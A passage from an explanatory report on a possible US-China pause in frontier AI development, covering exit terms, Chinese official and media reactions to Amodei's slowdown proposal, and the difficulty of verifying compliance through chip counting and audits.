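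A limit with an end date would do less lasting harm to the trailing side. Finke found that none of the earlier agreements he examined, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris climate agreement, set conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly provide for a single state's withdrawal. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organization would specify when development could safely resume. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to finish a large AI data centre.

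Finke warns that developers could spend the last part of a fixed-length pause preparing to expand. If the agreement let them stockpile chips, American companies could probably prepare on a larger scale, and China might end the pause further behind than when it started.

### What Chinese officials and commentators have said

Amodei's September call for a slowdown was the nearest thing to an offer that China has had to answer, although he spoke for a company. He wanted Washington to deny China advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools, and to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). In the example's terms, the leader would have slowed down voluntarily while cutting the follower's growth. Two months later, the Commerce Department did much of what he had asked about data centres abroad.

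The Chinese foreign ministry gave two rather different answers. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, made the charge of fearmongering on 14 September, as Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports. When a reporter asked him the next day how China assessed the risks of AI, he called for governments to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He said no single country or company could find effective solutions, and repeated Beijing's preference for the United Nations. He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown on other terms.

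State newspapers criticized the motive more harshly. Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* reports that the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" but also argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. China Daily said the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

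Qi cites two commentators by name, Ma Jihua, who follows telecoms, and Li Yong of a trade association. Both thought the talk of slowing down was meant to stop rivals from narrowing the gap. Neither specializes in AI safety, and a state newspaper chose to quote them, so their views are better evidence of the official line than of expert opinion. Mint reports that senior executives in China's AI industry have also generally not called for a slowdown.

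This fits the parity-first view in its weak form, since China rejected a slowdown while it was behind. But none of these speakers said China had to catch up first. They objected to the chip controls, the motive and China's exclusion, as the terms view predicts. The pressure view also fits, because the commentators clearly thought China was gaining. The slow-the-leader view fits the evidence least well, though Amodei's package was a poor test of it.

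The most interesting Chinese statement may be an earlier proposal, mentioned by the Center for American Progress, to jointly test and perhaps regulate AI capabilities that could do serious harm. Nobody has said what the regulation would limit, but the proposal resembles a pause above a capability threshold, and it came from the trailing side.

### Whether anyone could check compliance

Even an offer that suited both countries could fail because neither could verify the other's compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that inspectors could start counting chips in declared data centres immediately. Showing that those chips weren't part of a large training run would be much harder, because a government could spread the run over many sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. One promising answer is to limit the data links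 between small groups of chips, so that they can answer users' questions but can't train a large model together. Most other methods need years of research first.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for the missing technology. Relying on access makes an agreement with China harder, because China has kept its nuclear forces hidden from inspectors, although it does admit them to its chemical plants. Scher and Thiergart also point out that export controls make monitoring easier, because they leave fewer governments with many chips. Beijing could reasonably object to a system that worked better the fewer chips China had.

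Algorithms are even harder to control. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the technical advances behind two leading models, one American and one Chinese. Researchers had developed about half of these advances with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, an amount Scher calls "effectively undetectable". A country could therefore obey a compute ceiling and still improve its models in secret. Scher's partial answer is that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need enough chips to attract attention. He lists 28 ways to catch them, including whistleblowers, interviews and resident auditors, but some are not ready to use.

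Inspection would also be awkward for the United States, which has most of the chips and the most valuable secrets. According to Moskovsky Komsomolets, Trump said in late September that he did not want to cooperate closely with China on developing AI because he was unwilling to reveal secret data. The inspectors and auditors described in these studies would see much of that data.
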